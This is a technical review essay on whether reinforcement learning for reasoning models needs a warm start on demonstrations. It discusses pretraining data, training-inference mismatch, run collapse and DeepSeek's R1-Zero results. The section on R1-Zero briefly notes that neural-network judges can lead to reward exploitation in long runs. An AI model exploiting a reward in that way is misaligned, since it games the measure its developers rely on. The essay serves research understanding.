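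If the problem comes from pretraining, better pretraining data should fix it. Gandhi and colleagues checked 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even there. They then built two small training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed these habits and one from documents that mostly didn't. Llama matched Qwen's improvement under RL after further pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after further pretraining on the second.

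Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with the Llama model that opened its responses with an answer box and then repeated itself up to the 4,096-token limit. They mid-trained copies of it on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages, then repeated the RL recipe. More mathematics was not enough by itself to repair the model. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, its responses still began with an answer box, followed by the word "Solution" over and over. MegaMath-Web-Pro repaired it, with large gains after RL, and so did a bigger collection that Wang and colleagues built in the same style.

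Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, which explains little about what Llama was missing. One clue is how they made the bigger collection. They had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade sample pages for their usefulness in studying mathematics, trained a filter on the grades, and had the same model rewrite the noisy pages that passed. So the repaired model had been trained on a great deal of chatbot-written text.

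The benefits of mid-training didn't always appear in tests of the base model. Checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the later one did better afterwards. Wang and colleagues later trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with different kinds of worked solutions. Before RL, the version trained on long reasoning had the lowest average on four core mathematics tests, at 23.5%, compared with 25.5% for short solutions and 27.3% for a mixture. After RL, it was slightly ahead of the other two and level with Qwen2.5-3B. Choosing the most accurate base model would therefore have led to a slightly worse result after RL, which is evidence against judging readiness for RL by the starting success rate alone.

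### Models with known pretraining data

Wang and colleagues describe the pretraining of both Llama and Qwen as opaque, so no comparison between the two can isolate the cause. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and counted a response as correct only if the answer and every required step were right.

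In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. On new problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so the model became more reliable at what it could already do. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, but only when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. When they had 17 to 20, the reward stayed flat. This part of the study is consistent with the success-rate view.

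Zhang and colleagues next tested the effect of pretraining directly. In pretraining, the model saw problems about animals in zoos at every length from two to 20 operations, but any problems about teachers in schools had only two. They varied the share of school problems in pretraining, then ran RL on an equal mix of zoo and school problems of all lengths. With a share of 0% or 0.1%, the model failed to transfer its reasoning to school problems. With 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, though the pretraining examples had only two, and gained up to 60 points in pass@128.

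The 1% threshold isn't universal, because the content of the examples mattered as well as their number. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in every length, and the model's skill transferred to them even when RL included no school problems.

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with RL at equal compute. Mid-training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. RL takes about ten: two to generate the token, two to run the reference model and six for the update. Each RL token therefore takes about 5/3 as much compute. With six rollouts per problem and 2,048 tokens per rollout, 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems each use as much compute as mid-training on about 2.1 billion tokens.

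Dividing the compute between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Spending 20% of the compute on RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but 80% was better on problems with 15 to 20. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. So for a model that already knows the basic operations, mid-training may be a shortcut that enough RL can replace.

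However, the "RL alone" model in this comparison had already trained on 10 billion tokens of what would elsewhere count as demonstrations before RL began. Each document in its pretraining data was a question followed by a worked solution and an answer. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for focusing on RL instead of SFT after pretraining.

### The hidden warm start

The same could be true of many other base models. If a web page contains a problem and its worked solution, pretraining on it raises the probability of each token in the solution, just as SFT would. A base model trained on many such pages, or on chatbot answers that people posted online, has already had a warm start, though it isn't listed as a training stage. When direct RL works on such a model, it may work because of this data.

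Pretraining wouldn't need many worked solutions to match the amount in a warm start. A warm start of 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 tokens each is a million tokens, or one millionth of a trillion-token pretraining corpus. But the solutions probably help less when they are diluted. In the school experiment, 0.1% of pretraining, or about 10 million tokens, wasn't enough, while Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million in a separate stage just before RL. The models and tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but worked solutions seem to help more when they come late and all together, as they do in mid-training.

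Some of the experiments described as changes to pretraining were warm starts. Gandhi and colleagues made their 8.3-million-token sets by having Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer. For the set that worked, they also told it to include the desired habits in the thoughts, which made the set a collection of demonstrations from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues trained their final long-reasoning model on about 20 billion tokens in the last stage of mid-training. Of these, 30%, or about six billion tokens, were demonstrations of long worked reasoning, some of them distilled from DeepSeek's models. They still call the models they then trained with RL "Zero", after DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

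DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it didn't "explicitly teach the model how to reason" when training R1-Zero, which is accurate for the training after pretraining. But DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved some AIME problems before any RL, and it is hard to see how it could have done that without learning from a lot of worked mathematics. R1-Zero therefore shows that this model didn't need a separate SFT stage, but not that a model could learn to reason through RL without having seen demonstrations.

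Much of the other evidence for direct RL comes from Qwen models, whose training data is also undisclosed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training is probably why Qwen responds to RL so much better than Llama. Qwen's training data may have contained the test problems. If it did, RL may only be bringing out memorised answers, and even a reward unrelated to correctness can raise the score.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of language models, describes a cleaner test, because the institute published all of the training data. The developers removed overlaps between that data and the problems for RL and testing, then ran RL directly on the base model with 13,300 mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that, and pass@32 also improved. In a control run with random rewards,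 scores stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that the gains didn't come from memorised test answers.

So direct RL can work without contaminated tests, but the published data shows that the developers had prepared this model thoroughly. Mid-training included instruction data and reasoning traces from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Citing Gandhi and colleagues, the developers wrote some of the tasks specifically to exercise backtracking, self-evaluation and working backwards. They say they added the traces partly to prepare the model for direct RL. In a small trial, adding two of these reasoning datasets to web text raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18.4% to 26.8%.

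The developers also ran direct RL on two early versions of the base model with different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning data didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers, and its responses stayed short. This is close to a direct test of the view, but it compares only two data mixes, and both contained worked solutions.

Models without this kind of preparation are getting harder to find. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* calls mid-training a routine step for today's reasoning models. Whether the demonstrations come in mid-training or in SFT may make little difference to a developer choosing a recipe, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites direct RL as proof that models can discover reasoning for themselves.

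A defender of this view can also explain either result of direct RL, by inferring that the pretraining data contained demonstrations if it succeeds and lacked them if it fails. The view is therefore testable only where the data is public or where someone counts the habits before RL begins. Such tests have mostly supported it so far, but nearly all of them concern mathematics and puzzles, which the web covers well. They provide little evidence about tasks whose format hardly appears in pretraining text.

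### When the habits are there and the run still collapses

A model can still be unstable during RL after training on the kind of text that proponents of this view recommend. In one of their earlier experiments, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama on 90% mathematical web text and 10% long worked reasoning, which can include reflection and backtracking. The model performed much better after RL than with web text alone, while the same proportion of short worked solutions gave no improvement. But the runs with long reasoning were unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length.

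Replacing 1% of the web text with instruction data improved performance after about 150 steps, but accuracy still declined later and responses grew rapidly. Wang and colleagues then changed the RL prompt from a bare question-and-answer layout to one that described a conversation between a user and an assistant that reasons before answering. With the new prompt, response length rose smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training.

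Raising the limit on response length in stages finally worked. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. Response length then grew steadily, and accuracy kept improving to the end of the run. Wang and colleagues got this result by changing the RL settings, without new demonstrations or further pretraining, so missing habits can't have caused this particular collapse.

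## The view that unstable training is to blame

Wang and colleagues fixed their run by changing only the RL settings. Many of the collapses that researchers blame on a missing warm start may have similar causes. The model may have been able to learn the task before training damaged it. The fault might lie in the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the software that samples the rollouts, or a setting such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

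This explanation fits best when a run improves for a while and then loses its gains, as unstable runs typically do. If a model never finds a correct answer, its reward is flat from the start and better software won't help.

### Two programs, one model

Most RL systems run the model in two programs. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the rollouts, and a training engine calculates the gradients. Both load the same weights, so they should give every token the same probability, but their results differ slightly because computers round numbers and the two engines add them in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

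The training and inference engines usually assign almost the same probability to a token, but occasionally the difference is large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) includes a sentence by Qwen3-8B that begins "The problem states that". Where the inference engine chose "that", the training engine gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. In another model's RL run, the two engines' probabilities for a single token sometimes differed by a factor of about 2.7.

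The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". A rounding difference can make the two engines send the same token through different experts.

### What the mismatch does to an update

The basic policy-gradient formula assumes that the model being updated generated the rollouts. Rollouts from any other model are "off-policy", and the mismatch between the inference and training engines makes every rollout slightly off-policy. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the training engine gives it 0.4. The token appears in half of the rollouts, when it should appear in only 40% of them under the training engine's probabilities. An importance weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the token's gradient corrects for this, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

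Rollouts also go stale. Developers often split a large batch of them into mini-batches and update the model after each one, so the later mini-batches come from a model that no longer exists. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team write a token's full importance weight as the product of two ratios:

weight = (old model in training engine / old model in inference engine) × (new model in training engine / old model in training engine)

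Each term is the probability of the token. The first ratio measures the mismatch and the second measures staleness.

Clipping limits the second ratio. In Zheng and colleagues' recipe, a token in a better-than-average rollout stops contributing to the gradient once it becomes 27% more probable, and a token in a worse-than-average rollout stops once it becomes 20% less probable. This clipping can't remove the mismatch, which exists before the first update.

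Importance weights can correct the mismatch, but they add noise. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.05, the token gets a weight of 50 and can dominate the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gradient error. For a mixture-of-experts model after RL, the bound was more than 20 times higher with exact weights than with no correction. Developers therefore cap the weights or ignore tokens with extreme weights, which brings back some of the bias caused by the mismatch. According to Li and Liu (2025), bias pushes the model towards the wrong solution, and variance, or noise, can stall training.

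Yu and colleagues also show that the mismatch affects uncertain tokens most. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and D is the ratio of the two engines' odds, the weight is p + (1 − p)D. When D is 2, the weight is only 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99, but 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. In their measurements, D varied little with the model's confidence.

In *DeReason*, the run from the base model began with much higher entropy than the warm-started run, so it probably had more uncertain tokens. The same rounding errors would then do more harm in direct RL, and a warm start might stabilise training just by making the model more certain. Developers could test this conjecture by logging the weights from both starting points.

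### Why long responses are more fragile

The importance weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights. If every token's weight were 0.1% too high, the product would be too high by a factor of about 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent and about 1% per token, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 at 1,000 tokens and 2.7 at 10,000.

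Because these products vary so widely, most algorithms weight each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that this approximates the correct update by adding the tokens' errors instead of multiplying them. In the 0.1% example, adding gives 2 at 1,000 tokens, fairly close to the true value of 2.7. At 10,000 tokens it gives 11, but the true value is about 22,000. A training method that works for short answers can therefore fail once the model learns to reason at length.

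The mismatch can also grow during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, call this a vicious cycle and consider it especially serious for long reasoning and for agents that use tools. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that gradient noise and the mismatch increase together, so the problem depends on the training as well as on the software. They remedy this by halving the learning rate at set intervals until it reaches a minimum.

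### Collapse despite demonstrations

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests how much harm the mismatch does by itself. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, and compares training runs that use VeXact with runs that use vLLM, a standard inference engine. The runs train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. There are therefore no stale rollouts and no clipping, and the runs differ only in the mismatch.

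| Run | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to decline after step 280. A developer without the VeXact run for comparison could easily have blamed the model or the data.

GRPO didn't solve the problem. It compares each token's new probability with its old one, which can come from either the training engine or the inference engine. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with old probabilities from the training engine, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to near zero after step 1,665. A standard measure of how far the model had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps. With old probabilities from the inference engine, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward held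 at around 0.93, and training was also stable on two more random seeds.

Using the inference engine's probabilities fails because the gradient is still computed from the training engine's version of the model. An update that improves that version may not improve the one that generates the rollouts. In the first ten steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, for example rising after a bad rollout, while none did with VeXact.

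Both Qwen models in these experiments had been through post-training, so they had already learned from many demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model they had warm-started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They ran the inference engine at lower numerical precision than the training engine, which made the mismatch large. Training was stable with importance weights but collapsed quickly without them, and entropy fell sharply during the collapse.

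A warm start is therefore not enough to keep RL stable, and direct RL can be stable, as R1-Zero shows. But these experiments don't show that the mismatch causes the collapses seen in direct RL, because none of them compares runs with and without a warm start. The mismatch also can't explain the runs on the cell puzzles or the large star graphs, where the model began with no correct answers.

Developers can correct most of the damage without an exact engine. In the VeXact experiments, a run that capped the weights of single tokens and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the exact run. For mixture-of-experts models, Zheng and colleagues also tested Routing Replay, which makes the training engine reuse experts chosen earlier. When they split each batch into two or four mini-batches, training collapsed early unless they used both Routing Replay and clipping.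 With one update per batch, replaying the inference engine's choices reduced the mismatch but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because forcing the choice of experts also changes the model being optimized.

Small details of a correction can have large effects. Yu and colleagues cap weights more tightly for tokens the model is more certain about. In their first version, the cap for near-certain tokens was so tight that it acted on rounding errors in the stored probabilities. Setting a minimum width for the cap raised average accuracy from 29.02% to 34.78%, a larger gain than many of the differences researchers attribute to a warm start.

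### Three demonstrators, similar results

If instability is the main problem, the choice of demonstrations should matter less once training is stable. Zheng and colleagues tested this by warm-starting three copies of an experimental Qwen model, each on demonstrations from a different strong reasoning model: Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b, which come from different companies. After long RL with the same stable recipe, all three copies reached similar accuracy on competition mathematics. They conclude that researchers should focus more on RL itself and less on the details of the warm start.

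Every version had a warm start, so the experiment is evidence about which demonstrations to use, not about whether a model needs any. It also compares only good demonstrators on a subject that all three know well. Accuracy can't show whether the three models reason the same way.

### Same settings, different outcomes

The best evidence against blaming instability alone comes from Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), whose method, *InftyThink+*, has a model reason in rounds. The model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone, which keeps its context short. The researchers normally warm-start the model on demonstrations of this format. To test whether the warm start was necessary, they removed it and kept the RL settings the same.

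The run with a warm start improved steadily, while in the run without one, reward and test accuracy rose for about the first half of training and then fell sharply, and entropy exploded near the end. A second run without a warm start failed in the same way. Yan and colleagues repeated their main warm-started run three times, and it was stable each time.

They explain that a model without a warm start can't reliably write usable summaries, so its rewards are rare and noisy. That would explain a slow start, but this model was improving before it collapsed. The mismatch between the training and inference engines doesn't easily explain the collapse either, since the shared recipe ignored any token to which the training engine gave less than half or more than five times the inference engine's probability. But this filter works only on single tokens, and the correction that came closest to VeXact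 also discarded whole responses, so some harmful mismatch may have got through.

Yan and colleagues identify the model in the failed runs only as the "vanilla model". Their main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on long worked reasoning. If they used it in the failed runs too, the experiment shows the value of extra demonstrations for a model that already had reasoning training, not what happens to a true base model.

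Comparing runs with identical settings is the usual way to isolate one cause, but the settings can still suit one run better than the other. Yan and colleagues took theirs from their main experiments, which all began with a warm start. A model with higher entropy and more formatting errors might need a lower learning rate, a shorter response limit or a more lenient checker. So the experiment shows that a warm start prevents collapse with these settings, but not that direct RL would fail whatever the settings.

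If a warm start lets a model learn under a wider range of training settings, it saves the developer a lot of searching for settings that work, even if some would have worked without it.

### Warm starts that cause collapse

Demonstrations can also make training less stable. The GLM-V team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models on text and images, and reports in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) that RL became severely unstable or collapsed when the warm-start data contained a lot of meaningless reasoning. This agrees with the puzzle experiments of Cai, Wang and colleagues, in which RL couldn't undo a warm start on solutions to the wrong problems.

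Milder flaws did less harm. RL still worked after a warm start on data with inconsistent formatting or repetition, although clean data led to steadier training and better final performance. In one experiment, doubling the warm start from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised scores by about two points before RL but made almost no difference after it. So Zheng and colleagues are probably right that differences between good warm starts fade, but a bad one can do lasting harm.

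The team strongly recommends teaching the output format fully in the warm start instead of leaving it to RL. If the model often makes format errors, a reward that mixes format with correctness can destabilise training. Teaching the format is a more modest reason to use demonstrations than teaching reasoning, and a few examples might be enough to do it.

The team also found that adding an entropy bonus led to garbled text and eventually to collapse, so the *Long-MDR* remedy for low entropy can cause a different failure. Sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability (a "top-p" of 0.9) also increased the risk of garbling over time, and sampling from all tokens prevented it. The team suspects that the restriction kept the model from learning rare tokens properly. It may also have created a mismatch between the probabilities used in sampling and in training.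 If the sampler drops the last 10% and the training engine doesn't, a token with a probability of 0.45 in training turns up half the time in rollouts.

The team drew these lessons from building a product and reports no scores or repeated runs for most of them. All the models had a warm start, so the report can't show how often the same settings would ruin direct RL.

### What a fair ablation needs

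A fair test would start both arms from the same true base model, then train one with RL alone and the other with SFT followed by RL. Researchers should tune each arm separately, using the same number of trial runs. They should tune the learning rate, the limit on response length, the strictness of the checker and the correction for mismatch, because each has made the difference between success and collapse in at least one run.

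Both arms also need several random seeds. Yan and colleagues had two failures without a warm start and three stable repeats with one. If the warm start made no difference, both failures would fall in the arm without it one time in ten. With three runs per arm, three failures would all fall in that arm one time in 20, and with four runs per arm, four failures would do so one time in 70. Researchers should also test each finished model, since models trained with different seeds can learn different things even when their training rewards match.

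Both arms should use the same total compute, so the direct arm needs extra RL to make up for the SFT. Yan and colleagues' warm start made three passes over about 114,000 worked solutions. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, the warm start used as much compute as roughly a billion tokens of RL. One of their RL steps has 128 problems with eight rollouts each, or about ten million tokens if a rollout averages 10,000, so the direct arm would need about 100 extra steps. Those steps wouldn't save a run that had already collapsed, but they could close a small gap between two stable runs. This estimate doesn't include the resources needed to write the demonstrations.

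Researchers could test the instability explanation directly by running RL with and without the warm start, each once with an ordinary inference engine and once with an exact one such as VeXact. If the mismatch between training and inference causes direct RL to collapse, the exact engine should remove most of the warm start's advantage. Zheng and colleagues already have a stable recipe and a base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, so they could start with one extra run that skips the SFT.

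## The view that demonstrations hold the model back

On the first three views, some models need a warm start and others don't. On the fourth, a warm start holds the model back even when it prevents a collapse. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek hypothesises that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit a model's exploration, and that RL without them is better at producing new abilities. On this view, developers should reward correct answers and let the model work out how to reach them.

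Suppose the demonstrator's method solves a type of problem 60% of the time, and a better method solves it 90% of the time. If the base model uses the better method in 5% of its rollouts, about 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one that uses it, and RL will gradually favour it because it earns more reward. If SFT on the demonstrator's solutions cuts the 5% to 0.05%, fewer than 1% of groups contain one. The warm-started model begins with a high reward because it uses the demonstrator's method nearly every time, but it may stay near 60% for a very long time.

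If this view is right, the warm-started run should lead early and the direct run should overtake it later. A comparison wouldn't show this if it ended too early or if the direct run collapsed first. The view gives developers a reason to look for a way to prevent collapse without demonstrations, though it doesn't explain why runs collapse.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero very little guidance. It instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice about how to reason, such as checking the result. It used programs to score the answers because it found that using a neural network as the judge can lead to reward exploitation in long runs. It collected about 80,000 reasoning problems for RL, covering mathematics, programming contests, science and logic. The model was penalized for drifting from a reference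 copy, but DeepSeek periodically replaced that copy with the latest version of the model, so the penalty didn't tie the model to its starting point for the whole run.

The best-known evidence for the view is R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of competition problems in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more frequent after step 8,000.

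None of this shows that demonstrations would have made the model worse, which requires a comparison with a warm-started model.

### R1-Zero and its closest match

DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate models from R1's training. Dev1 is DeepSeek-V3-Base after the warm start, and Dev2 is Dev1 after the first stage of RL. To make the final R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model afresh on about 800,000 examples and ran RL again. Dev2 is the fairest comparison with R1-Zero, because Dev1 has had no RL and R1 has had a lot of other training.

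| Test | R1-Zero | Dev2 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero scores higher than Dev2 in mathematics and science but lower in programming and following instructions. The gap on AIME is about one problem in 30. The gap is much larger on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition. CNMO 2024 is also the cleaner test because it took place after the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so the pretraining text is unlikely to have contained the answers. Even the finished R1 scores nine points below R1-Zero on it.

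The view does not easily explain the programming scores, because there is no obvious reason why demonstrations would limit exploration in mathematics but not in code. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming contest problems while preparing the warm start, which may explain the scores. The gap on IF-Eval has little to do with exploration, since R1-Zero had almost no training in following instructions.

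Besides the warm start, Dev2 differs from R1-Zero in that its RL included a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a much smaller distilled model, where it made little difference to mathematics scores and slightly lowered programming scores. If the same is true of the large model, the language reward doesn't explain why Dev2 is behind in mathematics, and Dev2 leads in programming despite it.

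The difference in compute is a more serious problem. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours to train. All of R1's training took about 41,000, and Dev2 accounts for only part of that. DeepSeek also let R1-Zero write longer responses. R1-Zero may be better at mathematics simply because it had more than twice as much training.

The demonstrations are also an odd test of the hypothesis because they came largely from R1-Zero's outputs. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 tidy up the reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their examples to rewrite more. Dev2 therefore started from reasoning already learned through RL, in a style that people preferred, which should have given it a head start. If shorter training does not explain Dev2's lower mathematics scores, the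 rewriting may have removed something useful, and DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human assumptions allow.

The first version of the report favoured the warm start, reporting that demonstrations designed with "human priors" led to better performance than R1-Zero's, but it gave no scores for that comparison. It also listed lower scores for R1-Zero than the later version, 71.0% on AIME 2024 and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. Those scores would put Dev2 three points ahead on AIME instead of four behind, though still behind on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's comparison is therefore suggestive at best, and its strongest evidence for the view is the CNMO result.

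### A smaller model with a stronger demonstrator

DeepSeek's results on a smaller model favour demonstrations. It ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. When it instead trained the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's development, without any RL, the model scored 72.6%. DeepSeek adds that applying RL to models trained this way brings significant further gains, so learning from demonstrations had not stopped them from improving.

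Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, ran direct RL on the same base model and reached 48.1%. Their recipe was simpler than DeepSeek's because it rewarded only correctness and didn't penalize drifting from the base model. They used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict how much reward a partial response will earn. They report needing only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but they used 8,192 rollouts per step to DeepSeek's 512, so they probably sampled about twice as many in total.

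The run avoided several causes of failure in other direct runs. Hu and colleagues had removed training problems that a model never solved, and their base model usually followed the answer format from the start. They trained smaller Qwen2.5 models the same way, and all of them improved, but the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 17.9% on AIME 2024 and the 0.5-billion-parameter model only 1.0%. They didn't train a warm-started version for comparison.

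The two direct runs used different algorithms but scored within about a point of each other on all three tests they share. On AIME, both scored about 25 points below the model that imitated R1's reasoning. So for a model of this size, demonstrations from a much stronger model achieved far more than direct RL at this scale. DeepSeek's hypothesis is more plausible for the largest models, which may have no stronger model to imitate.

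### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* is the broadest test of direct RL on true base models. It trained ten of them with nearly identical settings, each on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. It matched problem difficulty to each model and gave weaker models a simpler prompt. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Training problems | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
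| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9 | 61.9 |

All ten models improved, including a Llama model larger than the one that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to stop after an answer, but Mistral-Small-24B improved in other ways too. The share of its responses showing verification and backtracking rose from almost none to about half, and its pass@k on two competition tests was 13 to 30 points higher after RL, even when k was as large as 128. So direct RL can greatly strengthen habits that a base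 model almost never shows, which is more than one would expect from the pretraining view.

Mistral-7B performed much worse than its score suggests. Most of its gain came from GSM8K, the easiest test. Many of its responses ran to the length limit, and the researchers who read them found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. The model also showed few of the reasoning habits at any point in training.

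The researchers could make other runs collapse by changing one setting. The strict format rule described earlier made Llama-3.1-8B collapse and also harmed Qwen2.5-7B, which could follow the format from the start but became less accurate later in training and produced shorter reasoning. Mistral-7B collapsed when it was trained on problems that were too hard, writing longer and longer responses without solving more of them. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the harder problems, and the easiest set led to lower accuracy and shorter responses.

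The number of rollouts per problem also mattered. With only one or four, Mistral-Small-24B became unstable and sometimes collapsed. After 100 steps, its accuracy was about six points higher with 32 rollouts than with eight. None of these remedies needs demonstrations, so a developer whose direct run fails can try them first.

### Short solutions, lower ceiling

The same researchers then tested whether demonstrations would help Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and ran RL from the versions saved after 100 and 500 steps. Both started well ahead of the base model, but the base model reached higher peak accuracy and wrote longer responses. The peak was lower after 500 steps of SFT than after 100. DeepSeek's hypothesis predicts this pattern.

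The reasoning habits changed in the same way. After 100 steps of SFT, the model never used verification, backtracking and enumeration (working through the possible cases) as often during RL as it did in the run from the base model. After 500 steps, its use of verification and enumeration declined late in training.

A second experiment replaced the mathematics solutions with OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used general instruction dataset. The table shows the best result within 100 iterations of RL.

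| SFT steps before RL | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

A warm start on about 10,000 examples, at 512 per step, lowered the score by five points. The drop was much larger on hard problems. After 4,000 steps of SFT, the model scored only about four points lower on GSM8K than the model without SFT, but it scored less than half as high on AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition.

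None of these demonstrations came from a model that reasons at length, though, and the mathematics solutions were short. SFT on such short solutions probably made the model less likely to check its work or try a second approach, leaving RL with fewer such attempts to reward. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar when Qwen stopped exploring its habits after training on empty reasoning. The original experiments are good evidence that short solutions limit what RL can achieve, but weak evidence about long demonstrations like those DeepSeek used. The researchers who ran those experiments suggest long reasoning as one way to improve the warm start.

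The RL settings may also have made the loss in accuracy look larger. They were the same as for the base models, and 100 iterations may not have been enough for a fine-tuned model to recover. They included a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If that reference was a copy of the fine-tuned starting point, the penalty kept pulling the model back towards short solutions. Hu and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model did better without this kind of penalty, so removing it might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

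### Help on visual mathematics, harm on video

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found that a warm start on demonstrations helped with mathematics problems that include diagrams and charts, but Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, found that it hurt performance on questions about videos. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL models that had already been through instruction training, so neither tested a true base model. The first three columns of the table below show the video tests, all with a 7-billion-parameter model. The last two show averages over four tests of visual mathematics.

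| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU | Visual mathematics, 3B model | Visual mathematics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 | 40.00 | 49.47 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 | 49.46 | 53.62 |
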